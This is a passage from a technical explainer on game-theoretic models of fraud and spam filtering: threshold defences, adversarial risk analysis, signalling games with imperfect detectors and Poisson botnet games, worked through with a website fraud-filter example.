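Dritsoula and colleagues let the attacker choose any pattern of behaviour $v$ and receive a reward $R(v)$ even if the defender detects it. Detection lowers the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount $c_d$ and raises the defender's by the same amount. With probability $1-p$ the sender is honest rather than an attacker and draws $v$ from a known distribution $P_N$. Flagging an honest sender lowers the defender's payoff by $c_{fa}$. The two sides move simultaneously and know each other's payoffs.

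The defender may use any classifier at all, yet loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward: flag every pattern that would earn the attacker at least $t$. With ten yes-or-no features, this reduces the $2^{1024}$ possible filters to at most 1,025. The defender has to pick the threshold at random. If the attacker mixes between two patterns with neighbouring rewards $r_{i-1}$ and $r_i$, both must pay equally well, so the chance of detection must rise by exactly enough to cancel the extra reward. Inside the range of thresholds in use, the defender therefore chooses $r_i$ with probability

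$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

The defender, in turn, must be indifferent about flagging each of these patterns, which requires

$$\alpha(v)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v),$$

where $\alpha(v)$ is the probability that the attacker uses $v$. The attacker thus imitates normal traffic, but only among the patterns with high rewards. As false alarms become more expensive, the defender moves to higher thresholds and the attacker earns more.

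These results assume that the attacker keeps the reward after detection. That assumption suits a malicious app that makes money until the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it, and the website's filter works the same way.

Roussillon and Loiseau remove this restriction and also allow the defender to be uncertain about the attacker's goals. An attacker of type $i$ gains $U_i^u(v)$ if undetected and loses $U_i^d(v)$ if detected, and the defender knows only the probability of each type. The best defence needs one number per type, $G_i$, which is the most the defender is willing to let that type gain. To hold type $i$ to $G_i$, the filter must flag $v$ with probability at least $(U_i^u(v)-G_i)/(U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v))$. The filter uses the highest of these values across the types, or zero if they are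 all negative. A defender can fit the $G_i$ to labelled data without knowing how common attacks are or what honest traffic looks like in general.

Roussillon and Loiseau tried this on 284,807 card payments, with a single type of fraudster who gains the amount of the payment if undetected and nothing otherwise. The defence depended heavily on the bank's cost of blocking a valid payment, which the bank can measure. When this cost was 0.6% of the payment, the filter flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time. When it was 7.4%, the filter did so about 10% of the time. In this simple case the flagging probability is $1-G/700$, where $G$ is the fraudster's expected gain per attempt in euros, so the higher cost raised that gain from about €70 to about €630.

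In the third model, from *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), the defender observes a sender $n$ times before deciding, much like judging an account on its record instead of judging each submission. Honest accounts behave according to a probability distribution $p$. The attacker chooses a distribution $q$ for its account and loses $c(q)$ from its payoff, a loss the defender doesn't share. At equilibrium the defender's errors fall exponentially with $n$, at the same rate as if the defender were testing $p$ against $q^*$, the distribution that minimises $c(q)$. This happens because, with a long record, elaborate disguises no longer gain the attacker enough to offset the larger $c(q)$.

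This requires every behaviour open to the attacker to be closer to $q^*$ than to honest behaviour in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In one numerical example that broke the condition, the error rate was multiplied by about $e^{-0.032}$ per observation instead of the predicted $e^{-0.111}$, so halving the error took about 22 observations instead of 6. The condition is likely to fail when a fraudster can behave almost like an honest sender for months.

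Each of the three games has the same best responses as some zero-sum game, which makes it solvable. When the attacker is penalised for being detected, the defender gains what the attacker loses. None of the games covers a ban that hurts the attacker without helping the operator, so the website's payoff table must be solved separately.

### Varying one payoff

The attacker's loss from a blocked fraud is the least certain entry in the table. The operator can look up what accounts sell for, but the attacker may pay less for them or lose more than the account. To see how much this uncertainty matters, suppose that the operator must choose one filter and keep it, and the attacker then picks the best reply.

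| Attacker's loss per blocked fraud | Reply to strict filter | Reply to lenient filter | Operator's loss, strict | Operator's loss, lenient | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €2 | Disguised | Bold | €38 | €43.60 | Strict |
| €2 to €4 | Disguised | Disguised | €38 | €35.60 | Lenient |
| €4 to €16 | None | Disguised | €18 | €35.60 | Strict |
| Over €16 | None | None | €18 | €3.60 | Lenient |

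The recommended filter changes at €2, €4 and €16. Above €2, the lenient filter is best, because bold frauds are no longer the most profitable against it and the strict filter's extra false alarms cost more than it saves. Above €4, the strict filter is best because it deters fraud altogether. Above €16, the lenient filter does too, and it becomes the best choice again. Testing only €2.50 and €3.50 would have missed all three changes, since the lenient filter is best at both values.

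The sizes of the possible mistakes also matter. An operator who assumes €3 and picks the lenient filter loses €17.60 more than necessary if the true figure is €5, whereas one who picks the strict filter loses only €2.40 more than necessary if it is €3.

Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, ran a larger check of this kind. An organisation chooses among ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9, and a hacker sees the choice and decides whether to attack. With fixed estimates of the hacker's payoffs and chance of success, the solution was level 8. They then solved the game 10,000 more times, varying the hacker's appetite for risk and estimated chance of success. Level 8 was best in 25% of the runs and level 9 in 42%. The largest loss from staying with level 8 was 42.5% of the best attainable expected utility.

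Level 8 was so fragile because it was the weakest protection that deterred the hacker as first estimated. A defender who optimises against a known attacker chooses just enough protection to deter that attacker. The website's operator would do the same if it could mix the filters. If accounts cost €5, using the strict filter 82% of the time is just enough to keep the attacker away, for a loss of about €15.40. If they actually cost €4.50, the attacker comes back and the loss rises to about €37.60, whereas using the strict filter all the time would still have limited the loss to €18.

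### Common knowledge

The games above all assume common knowledge of payoffs. Hidden types weaken this assumption but don't remove it. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the defender doesn't know which type it faces, but both sides know the list of types, their payoffs and their probabilities. An attacker that sees the defence before acting doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, but the defender still needs to know the attacker's.

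Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) prove in *SHERLOC* that, for linear models, past attacks cannot uniquely determine what an attacker knows about the model, which changes it can make and what it wants. For any choice of two of these, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. Their method therefore looks for any attacker that would have behaved as observed. Defences built on these inferred attackers still achieved about 90–100% of the robustness gain that knowing the true attacker would have given.

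This is encouraging for an operator who wants to predict behaviour under the current filter, but it helps less in predicting the effect of a change of policy. Under the lenient filter, every attacker whose loss per blocked fraud is between €2 and €16 sends disguised frauds, so the operator can't tell from the logs whether that loss is €3 or €5. That difference determines whether switching to the strict filter would drive the attacker away.

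### Adversarial risk analysis

In adversarial risk analysis, Gallego Alcalá's alternative to such games, the defender simulates the attacker's reasoning to estimate the probability of each attack, rather than searching for an equilibrium. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a procedure that works as follows when the attacker can see the defence.

1. List the attacker's options and what the attacker knows when choosing.
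2. Put probability distributions on the attacker's payoffs and on the attacker's own estimates of success.
3. Draw one set of values from these distributions and find the attack that would be best for that attacker against each defence.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which attack $a$ is best against defence $d$ estimates $p_D(a\mid d)$, the probability that the attacker replies to $d$ with $a$.
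5. Choose the defence with the highest expected payoff,

$$d^*=\arg\max_d\sum_a p_D(a\mid d)\,\psi_D(d,a),$$

where $\psi_D(d,a)$ is the defender's expected payoff when $d$ meets $a$.

In the website example, suppose the attacker's loss per blocked fraud is equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €6. Against the strict filter, a third of the simulated attackers stay away and the rest send disguised frauds, so the operator's expected loss is €31.30. Against the lenient filter, a third send bold frauds and the rest send disguised ones, so the expected loss is €38.30. The operator should therefore choose the strict filter, even though the lenient one was better when the attacker's loss was set at €3, the average of this distribution. Ekin and colleagues found a similar reversal. Their recommendation moved from level 8 to level 9 when they included uncertainty about the hacker, and it stayed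 at level 9 when they made the uncertainty about the hacker's chances much larger.

The same approach can be built into the filter. Dalvi and colleagues' corrected filter relied on knowing exactly how the spammer would reply. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a version that instead assigns a probability to each possible reply. In their test, a spammer could add one word typical of legitimate mail. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 19% of spam before the attack and 50% after it, while the adjusted filter missed about 18%. This method requires a model of how likely each message is among spam and among legitimate mail, which many modern classifiers don't provide.

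Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work. It is hardest to apply when the attacker can't see the defence. The operator must then guess which filter the attacker expects, and that depends on what the attacker believes about the operator. Each further level of this reasoning replaces one guess with three new ones. Analysts usually stop after a level or two, and Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned beyond the second.

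| Approach | What the modeller must supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with known payoffs | Single values for both sides' payoffs and chances | Small errors change the answer; there may be several equilibria and no rule for choosing between them |
| Equilibrium with attacker types | A list of types, with payoffs and probabilities known to both sides | The real attacker isn't on the list, or has different beliefs |
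| Adversarial risk analysis | The defender's own payoffs, distributions for the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, and a rule for how the attacker decides | The distributions are wrong or too narrow; the computation is heavy |

Banks and colleagues also object that equilibrium models are pessimistic and assume opponents with unlimited ability to calculate. Dritsoula and colleagues have a good answer for games like theirs, which is that the defender's equilibrium strategy limits the damage even from an irrational attacker. Adversarial risk analysis offers no such limit, because it optimises against the attackers the defender thought of. The equilibrium strategy is therefore safer if the payoffs are close to zero-sum. For the website, whose payoffs are not, a distribution over the uncertain payoff is easier to justify than a single guess.

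The distribution needs its own sensitivity check, as Ekin and colleagues also recommend. For the website, as long as the attacker loses less than €16 per blocked fraud, the lenient filter can be the better choice only if the operator is more than 70% sure that this loss is between €2 and €4. If all the remaining probability is above €4, the operator has to be more than 88% sure.

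## Solving a signalling game with a hidden attacker

Even an operator who knows exactly what attackers gain and lose still can't tell who sent a particular submission. Signalling games model this problem.

### Types, messages, evidence and beliefs

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect detector to the standard signalling game. The resulting game has four steps.

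1. Chance gives the sender a type $\theta$, such as honest or malicious. Both players know the probability $p(\theta)$ of each type.
2. The sender, who knows the type, chooses a message $m$. On the website this is the submission, and staying silent is also a choice.
3. The detector produces evidence $e$, either an alarm or no alarm, with probability $\lambda(e\mid\theta,m)$. Neither player controls the result.
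4. The receiver sees $m$ and $e$ but not $\theta$, and takes an action $a$, such as accepting or blocking.

Before acting, the receiver forms a belief $\mu(\theta\mid m,e)$, the probability that the sender is of type $\theta$ given the message and the evidence. If $\sigma_S(m\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a sender of type $\theta$ sends $m$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mu(\theta\mid m,e)=\frac{\lambda(e\mid\theta,m)\,\sigma_S(m\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\lambda(e\mid\theta',m)\,\sigma_S(m\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}.$$

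The numerator is the chance that a sender has type $\theta$, sends $m$ and produces evidence $e$. The denominator sums this quantity over all types. Without a detector, the $\lambda$ terms drop out.

The formula requires the senders' strategy, which the receiver can't observe. That strategy depends on how the receiver will act, so the modeller has to find both strategies together. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each type of sender does as well as it can against the receiver's strategy, and the receiver does as well as it can for every message and every piece of evidence, given its belief. The belief must follow Bayes' rule wherever the formula's denominator is positive. Where the denominator is zero, because no type ever sends the message, the definition allows any belief.

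### Finding an equilibrium by hand

In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the message reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, and the receiver learns only from the evidence. In a partly separating equilibrium, the types send the same messages with different probabilities, so the receiver learns something but remains unsure of the type.

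To solve a small game, a modeller tries these patterns in turn:

1. Guess a pattern for the senders.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute the receiver's beliefs under that pattern.
3. Find the receiver's best action for each belief.
4. Check whether any type of sender would now do better with a different message. If not, the guess is an equilibrium.
5. If every pure pattern fails, look for mixed strategies that make each side indifferent.

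In this example, 1,000 people could submit something to the website. Of these, 800 are honest and always submit. The other 200 are malicious and can either submit a fraud or stay away. The alarm sounds for 80% of frauds and 10% of honest submissions. The operator gets 1 for accepting an honest submission, −2 for accepting a fraud and 0 for blocking either. An attacker gets 1 if the operator accepts the fraud, −0.5 if the operator blocks it and 0 for staying away.

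If the operator believes that a submission is a fraud with probability $\mu$, accepting it is worth $(1-\mu)-2\mu=1-3\mu$, so the operator should accept when $\mu$ is below 1/3 and block when it is above. If the operator blocks a share $x$ of all frauds, sending one is worth $(1-x)-0.5x=1-1.5x$ to an attacker, so attackers want to send when $x$ is below 2/3.

Under separation, honest people would send and attackers would stay away. The operator would then accept every submission, even those that set off the alarm, because all of them would be honest. But an attacker could gain 1 for certain by sending a fraud, so separation is not an equilibrium.

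Under pooling, all 200 attackers would send. The alarm would sound for 160 frauds and 80 honest submissions, so after an alarm the operator would believe that a submission is fraudulent with probability 2/3 and would block it. Among the 760 submissions without an alarm, only 40 would be frauds, or 5.3%, and the operator would accept. With 80% of frauds blocked, attackers would lose 0.2 on average and prefer to stay away, so pooling fails too.

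That leaves mixing. If a share $s$ of the attackers send, the operator is indifferent about alarmed submissions when

$$\frac{160s}{160s+80}=\frac13,$$

which gives $s$ = 25%. Fifty attackers send, and 40 of the 120 alarms are for frauds. Attackers are indifferent when the operator blocks 2/3 of all frauds. The alarm catches 80% of them, so the operator must block a share $b$ of alarmed submissions with $0.8b=2/3$, or 83.3%. It accepts everything else. Neither side can gain by changing alone, and this is the only equilibrium of the game.

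### Why a better detector means less blocking

If the detector improves to catch 90% of frauds with the same rate of false alarms, then in equilibrium attackers send frauds 22.2% of the time instead of 25%, and the operator blocks 74.1% of the submissions that trigger an alarm instead of 83.3%.

With the better detector, more frauds set off the alarm, so the operator can block a smaller share of alarms and still block two-thirds of frauds, the point at which attackers stop gaining. If it kept blocking 83.3% of alarms, attackers would lose money and stay away, all the alarms would be false, and the operator would want to start accepting them. Attackers also send less, because the operator is willing to mix blocking and accepting only when exactly a third of alarms are for frauds. That requires 40 frauds that set off the alarm per 1,000 people, which now takes about 44 attackers instead of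 50.

| Share of frauds that set off the alarm | Attackers who send | Alarmed submissions blocked | Frauds blocked | Honest submissions blocked | Operator's payoff per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 10% | 560 |
| 80% | 25% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 8.3% | 700 |
| 90% | 22.2% | 74.1% | 66.7% | 7.4% | 711 |

The detector in the first row is too weak to deter any attacker. Even if the operator blocks every submission that triggers an alarm, 40% of frauds get through, so all the attackers send and pooling is an equilibrium. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% is worth 140 to the operator, while raising it to 90% adds only 11. The share of frauds blocked doesn't reflect this last gain, because it stays at two-thirds. The gain comes from attackers sending fewer frauds and the operator mistakenly blocking fewer honest submissions.

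### What the game adds to a threshold

Whoever sets an ordinary threshold also weighs the chance of fraud against the cost of errors, but takes the share of frauds from past data and treats it as fixed. With 200 frauds per 1,000 people in the data, the best rule is to block every submission that raises an alarm. Attackers then leave, the next batch of data contains no fraud, and the best rule is then to accept everything. In the game, the amount of fraud is part of the solution, so the recommended policy accounts for how attackers respond to it.

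The mixed equilibrium also depends differently on payoffs, because each side's payoffs determine the other side's behaviour. If the harm from an accepted fraud doubles from 2 to 4, attackers send 12.5% of the time instead of 25%, and the operator still blocks 83.3% of alarms. If an attacker's loss from a blocked fraud doubles from 0.5 to 1, attackers still send 25% of the time, but the operator blocks only 62.5% of alarms. A heavier penalty therefore benefits honest senders, who are blocked less often, but does not reduce fraud. An operator can test this prediction by raising the penalty and counting frauds.

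Most filters compute a score with many possible values, so instead of blocking at random, the operator can set a fixed threshold that two-thirds of frauds score above. Attackers adjust their volume until a submission exactly at the threshold has a one-in-three chance of being a fraud.

The signalling game assumes that the operator decides what to do with each submission when it arrives and can't commit to a policy in advance. An operator that could visibly commit to blocking slightly more than 83.3% of the submissions that trigger the alarm would deter all attackers and earn about 733 per 1,000 people, compared with 700 in the equilibrium. The game is therefore a better model of moderators who judge cases one at a time than of a filter that stays in place for months.

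### Findings on detector quality

Pawlick and colleagues study a game in which both types of sender want the receiver to misidentify them. The choice of message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, and the alarm indicates that the message doesn't match the type. The game fits a network with honeypots, which are decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to access. The defender is the sender and can make a decoy look busy or a real machine look idle. The attacker is the receiver and decides whether to attack. The game doesn't fit the website, where honest senders want the operator to recognise them.

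No separating equilibrium exists in this game, because the sender never wants to reveal the type. When one type is rare enough, the receiver ignores the message and the alarm and acts on the prior probability, and senders of both types pool. When the types are more evenly balanced, the receiver relies on the alarm, and only a partly separating equilibrium remains. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, point out that conventional signalling games of deception have pooling equilibria at every prior, so the detector removes them here. A better detector removes them over a wider range of priors.

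In the main numerical case, the detector catches 90% of deceptive messages and raises a false alarm for 30% of truthful ones. Pooling disappears when honeypots make up between 19% and 67% of machines. When they make up 28%, the defender leaves a honeypot looking idle 47% of the time and makes a real machine look idle 9% of the time. The attacker trusts what it sees when there is no alarm and distrusts it 83% of the time when there is one. The sender formulas in Pawlick and colleagues' theorems, which Zhang and colleagues repeat, don't give the 47% and 9%, so a modeller should derive such probabilities from the indifference conditions.

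Detectors of equal quality can have opposite effects on how often messages are truthful. Pawlick and colleagues measure quality as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. They call a detector aggressive if its true-positive rate is higher than its true-negative rate, and conservative if it is lower. They prove that when the equilibrium is unique and both kinds of correct guess are worth the same to the receiver, at least half of all messages are truthful under an aggressive detector and at most half under a conservative one. When the types are fairly balanced, their formula gives 75% truthful messages for a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, but only 25% for one of the same quality with rates of 70% and 10%.

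In numerical experiments, for a given detector quality, the receiver did best when the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal, and a better detector never hurt the receiver. Neither pattern is proved in general. The sender sometimes gained from a better detector too. In the honeypot example, the defender is the sender and the attacker is the receiver. When a tenth of the machines were honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignored it and attacked everything. An attacker with a good detector heeded its alarms and sometimes withdrew from real machines. The defender gained more from these withdrawals than it lost from weaker deception. When 40% of the machines were honeypots, the defender did best if the attacker had the poorest detector.

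Zhang and colleagues also describe a game in which the penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie, and the sender's private information is a number instead of one of two types. Senders in the lower part of the range each exaggerate by a predictable amount, so the receiver can work out the truth. Near the top there is no room left to exaggerate, so reports bunch together and the receiver cannot tell senders apart. Deception succeeds in that region, and the receiver can investigate there.

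### Updating beliefs over several periods

When the same account returns, the operator can start from its earlier belief. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, apply Bayes' rule at every stage. If $b^k(\theta)$ is the belief at stage $k$, $h^k$ the history of both players' actions, and $\sigma^k(a^k\mid h^k,\theta)$ the probability that type $\theta$ takes the observed action $a^k$,

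$$b^{k+1}(\theta)=\frac{b^k(\theta)\,\sigma^k(a^k\mid h^k,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b^k(\theta')\,\sigma^k(a^k\mid h^k,\theta')}.$$

Evidence from a detector would multiply the odds by another factor, $\lambda$, as before. On the website, an alarm multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a submission without an alarm multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Suppose malicious accounts send frauds as often as honest accounts send honest submissions, and the detector's errors are independent. The operator's belief that an account is malicious then rises from 20% to 66.7% after one alarm and 94.1% after two. If the submission after the first alarm doesn't trigger another, the belief falls to 30.8%, just below the operator's cut-off of 1/3.

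Huang and Zhu expect beliefs to become more accurate as observations accumulate, but this happens only if the types behave differently. An attacker who plans ahead may send harmless material for months, so that the fractions in Bayes' rule are the same for both types and the belief doesn't change. Their model allows for this because each player maximises the total payoff over all stages. It also gives the defender a private type, such as how well trained its staff are, so neither side knows the other's type.

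Solving the game is harder because beliefs have to be computed forwards from the first stage and optimal strategies backwards from the last. Beliefs at stage 5 depend on strategies at stages 1 to 4, and those strategies depend on what each player expects to gain later. Huang and Zhu start with arbitrary beliefs, compute strategies backwards, use them to update the beliefs, and repeat until nothing changes. They conclude that no equilibrium exists if this process doesn't settle. That seems too strong, because *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) cites a proof that every finite game of this kind has at least one. Huang and Zhu's method lets strategies depend only on the current state, not on the whole history, so it may miss an equilibrium that exists.

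A modeller can also accept an approximate solution. *When to Deceive* (2025) requires consistent beliefs at every stage of a deception game but lets each player fall short of the best payoff by a small amount $\epsilon$. Zhu prefers dynamic Stackelberg games for repeated deception, a choice that makes sense when one side commits to a policy for the whole period.

### Whether players would learn the equilibrium

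None of this shows that real players would reach the equilibrium. One way to study whether they would is fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing actions with the frequencies seen so far, and plays a best response to those frequencies. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network of real machines and honeypots, each of which looks either busy or quiet. Real machines look busy with a fixed probability, since they have work to do, and only the honeypots' appearance is a strategic choice.

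The equilibrium has three forms, depending on the share of honeypots. When there are few, the attacker attacks every machine. With more, it attacks all quiet machines and some busy ones, and with more still, it attacks only some of the busy ones. Xu and colleagues proved that fictitious play converges to the equilibrium, using an earlier theorem that covers any game where one player has two strategies and there are no accidental ties between payoffs. With the real machines' behaviour fixed, the honeypot has two strategies and the attacker has four (attack or not, for each appearance). The best honeypot share for the defender is at the boundary between two forms of equilibrium, where such ties occur, so Xu and colleagues choose a share slightly to one side of that boundary.

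In one simulation of 100,000 rounds, real machines looked busy half the time and about 29% of all machines were honeypots. After roughly 10,000 rounds, the attacker's attack frequencies settled near the equilibrium, which was to attack 80% of the machines that looked busy and none that looked quiet.

The website example also has two strategies on one side and four on the other, with no ties, so the theorem covers it. But only the average of play over all past rounds converges. In any single round, each player in fictitious play picks one best response, so the operator would keep switching between blocking all alarms and blocking none. Xu and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the exact share of honeypots and exactly how real machines behave. The website operator would similarly need to know how often attackers send, which requires accurate labels.

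Other learning methods do worse with mixed equilibria. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested four algorithms that improve strategies in small steps, including PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. All four reliably reached the equilibrium when it was unique and strict, meaning that any player who deviated would do worse. When the only equilibrium was partly separating, three failed to converge and the fourth succeeded only from some starting points. They proved part of this pattern by showing that an equilibrium in which every message is used is stable under small disturbances if and only if it is strict. This kind of stability guarantees that two standard families of algorithms converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium.

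In a mixed equilibrium, by contrast, each player is indifferent between the actions it mixes, so a player who deviates slightly has no incentive to return. The website's equilibrium of 25% and 83.3% is mixed, so it is more believable as a long-run average than as a forecast for a particular week.

### Beliefs about messages nobody sends

The main weakness of signalling games is that they often have several equilibria, and some depend on arbitrary beliefs about messages that nobody sends. Suppose the website has no detector but offers an optional identity check, and 40% of senders are malicious. A sender gets a payoff of 1 if accepted and 0 if blocked. Taking the check lowers an honest sender's payoff by 0.2 and an attacker's by 1.5, because the attacker has to buy a stolen identity. The operator's payoffs are as before, so it blocks when the chance of fraud is above 1/3.

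In one equilibrium, honest senders take the check, attackers don't, and the operator accepts only verified submissions. In another, nobody takes the check and the operator blocks everything. The second equilibrium holds because the operator believes that anyone who did take the check would probably be an attacker. No verified submission ever arrives, so this belief is never tested and Bayes' rule doesn't constrain it. The operator earns 600 per 1,000 senders in the first equilibrium and nothing in the second.

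Game theorists have proposed refinements, extra conditions that rule out such equilibria. Under the Intuitive Criterion of Cho and Kreps, the receiver must not attribute an unexpected message to a type of sender that couldn't gain from it under any reasonable response, if another type could. The check lowers an attacker's payoff by 1.5, leaving a loss of at least 0.5, while an honest sender can gain 0.8. The operator should therefore conclude that a verified sender is honest, which rules out the equilibrium in which the operator blocks everything.

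If a stolen identity costs only 0.9, an attacker could gain 0.1 by taking the check, so the Intuitive Criterion no longer rules out the bad equilibrium. A stronger condition called D1 attributes the message to the type that would gain from it under a wider range of responses. Honest senders gain if the operator accepts more than 20% of verified submissions, and attackers gain only above 90%, so D1 attributes the message to honest senders. But if the operator acted on that belief and accepted every verified submission, attackers would start taking the check too, and the belief would be wrong. D1 rejects the bad equilibrium but doesn't describe what would replace it. In one equilibrium of this game, all honest senders and 75% of attackers take the check, and the operator accepts 90% of verified submissions.

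Both conditions require the receiver to know the senders' payoffs and to reason about an unexpected message. Fudenberg and He instead derive the receiver's beliefs from learning. In Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, senders try out messages to see how receivers respond, and receivers record which types sent which messages. Types with more to gain from a message try it more often, so receivers learn from experience which types are likely to send it. This approach is easier for an operator to justify, but it requires a large population of senders who keep experimenting.

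Konicki and colleagues adapted a standard game-solving algorithm to compute perfect Bayesian equilibria, using a stricter definition that also ranks unreached situations by plausibility. They proved that it works for two-player zero-sum games. In about 2,000 test games that weren't zero-sum and had payoffs of around 10, no player could gain more than about 0.01 on average by changing a single decision. At a decision point that play never reaches, the algorithm divides the belief equally among the most plausible situations. This equal split is a convention, so a modeller should check whether the recommended policy changes under other beliefs.

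The best solution for a filter is often to model honest senders realistically enough that every message is used. In Xu and colleagues' network, real machines sometimes look busy and sometimes quiet, so Bayes' rule applies to both, and the equilibrium is unique except at two particular honeypot shares. The main website example avoids the problem the same way, because honest people always send and sometimes set off the alarm. If a few honest senders took the identity check for reasons of their own, the operator would have data on verified submissions and wouldn't need to invent a belief about them. The operator could also create such data by offering the check free to a random sample of long-standing accounts, though these may not represent the people who would pay for it.

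## Extending the model to an unknown number of targets

A fraudster who has written a convincing submission can send it to hundreds of websites without knowing how many will process it or how good their filters are. The signalling game with one receiver can't represent this. Extending it requires a game with a random number of players.

### Poisson games

*Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (Myerson, 1998) analyses games whose players don't know how many others are taking part. In a Poisson game, the number of players follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events such as calls reaching a switchboard in an hour. If the expected number is $n$, the probability of exactly $m$ players is $e^{-n}n^m/m!$. The variance equals the mean, so when $n$ is 1,000 the standard deviation is about 32, and the actual number nearly always lies between 900 and 1,100.

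The Poisson distribution makes these games tractable because a Poisson count splits cleanly. Suppose each receiver independently accepts a message with probability $p$ and refuses it otherwise. The probability of exactly $j$ acceptances and $k$ refusals is the chance that there are $j+k$ receivers, times the chance that $j$ of them accept:

$$e^{-n}\frac{n^{j+k}}{(j+k)!}\binom{j+k}{j}p^j(1-p)^k=\left[e^{-np}\frac{(np)^j}{j!}\right]\left[e^{-n(1-p)}\frac{(n(1-p))^k}{k!}\right].$$

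The right-hand side is a product of two Poisson probabilities, one with mean $np$ and one with mean $n(1-p)$. Acceptances and refusals are therefore independent Poisson counts, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. This would be false if there were exactly 1,000 receivers, because 300 acceptances would then imply 700 refusals. The same argument works for any number of categories, so a modeller can split the receivers by type, then by what their detectors show, then by action, and still have independent Poisson counts.

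Poisson games have another useful property, environmental equivalence, which means that a player expects as many other players as an outsider expects players in total. Taking part is evidence that the game is large, so it raises the player's estimate of the total by exactly one. The player then subtracts one for itself, which leaves the outsider's estimate. Myerson proved that only Poisson games combine this property with independent counts of each action.

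### The botnet recruitment game

Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games*, combined Poisson games with signalling games that include a detector. They wanted to know how to stop a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, from recruiting new members. In October 2016, a botnet of about 100,000 devices, many of them poorly secured household equipment, overwhelmed a company that directs internet traffic to Twitter, Reddit and other sites. Pawlick and Zhu considered a variant of this attack in which attackers hijack heating and air-conditioning controllers to put a sudden load on the power grid.

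The sender is someone trying to log in, either an honest user or an attacker. After several failed attempts, the sender persists or withdraws. The receivers are the devices, and there are three types:

- Weak receivers have no useful detector and accept everyone.
- Strong receivers have a detector and can block a suspicious sender.
- Active receivers have the same detector and can also respond actively, for example by reporting the sender to its internet provider.

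Receivers form beliefs by Bayes' rule from the message and their own evidence, as in the one-receiver game. An attacker gains something from each acceptance, loses a little from each block and loses more from each active response. If $w_a$ is the attacker's payoff from one receiver that takes action $a$, $\pi_a$ the share of receivers expected to take it, and $s$ the probability that the attacker persists, the attacker's expected payoff is

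$$U=n\,s\sum_a w_a\,\pi_a .$$

Pawlick and Zhu assume that honest users always persist, that every receiver accepts when there is no alarm, and that strong receivers would block attempts that trigger an alarm if all attackers persisted. They also require active receivers to prefer blocking at some intermediate attack rate, but the published condition for this seems to be missing a "not". *Proactive Population-Risk Based Defense Against Denial of Cyber-Physical Service Attacks* (Pawlick, 2017) presents an earlier version of the model and correctly states that there is no attack rate at which accepting and responding actively are both better than blocking.

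The equilibrium then depends on what is needed to make persisting unprofitable for attackers, and on whether the receiver gains from an active response when they all persist.

| What makes persisting unprofitable | Active response doesn't pay | Active response pays |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking alone | Vulnerable attacker | Vulnerable attacker |
| Blocking plus active response | Status quo | Active deterrence |
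| Neither | Status quo | Resistant attacker |

In the status-quo equilibrium, receivers with detectors block whenever there is an alarm, but all attackers persist. Pawlick and Zhu think this describes current botnets, which lose almost nothing when a secure device locks them out. All attackers also persist in the resistant-attacker equilibrium, even though active receivers respond to every alarm. In the other two equilibria, attackers persist only some of the time. Vulnerable attackers are averse enough to being blocked that no receiver needs to respond actively, whereas active deterrence depends on the active receivers.

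### From devices to classifiers

The game carries over to classifiers if one sender offers the same thing to many of them.

| In the botnet game | One evasive input, many filters | One poisoned source, many curators |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Honest author or fraudster | Honest or malicious publisher of data |
| Receivers | Websites that run their own filters | People who choose sources for training sets |
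| Weak receiver | Has no working filter | Adds sources unchecked |
| Strong receiver | Blocks suspicious submissions | Leaves out suspicious sources |
| Active receiver | Also reports the sender to its host | Also reports the source to its host |
| Persisting | Sending the disguised submission | Publishing the altered data |

There appears to be no published Poisson signalling game for classifiers, so this mapping is an untested proposal. Pawlick and Zhu come close when they mention email programs that differ in how well they recognise phishing, and they list fake product reviews among other possible uses. The closest published model is in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018), where one attacker sends the same altered inputs to several learners. The number of learners is fixed and known, and the learners have no types or detectors.

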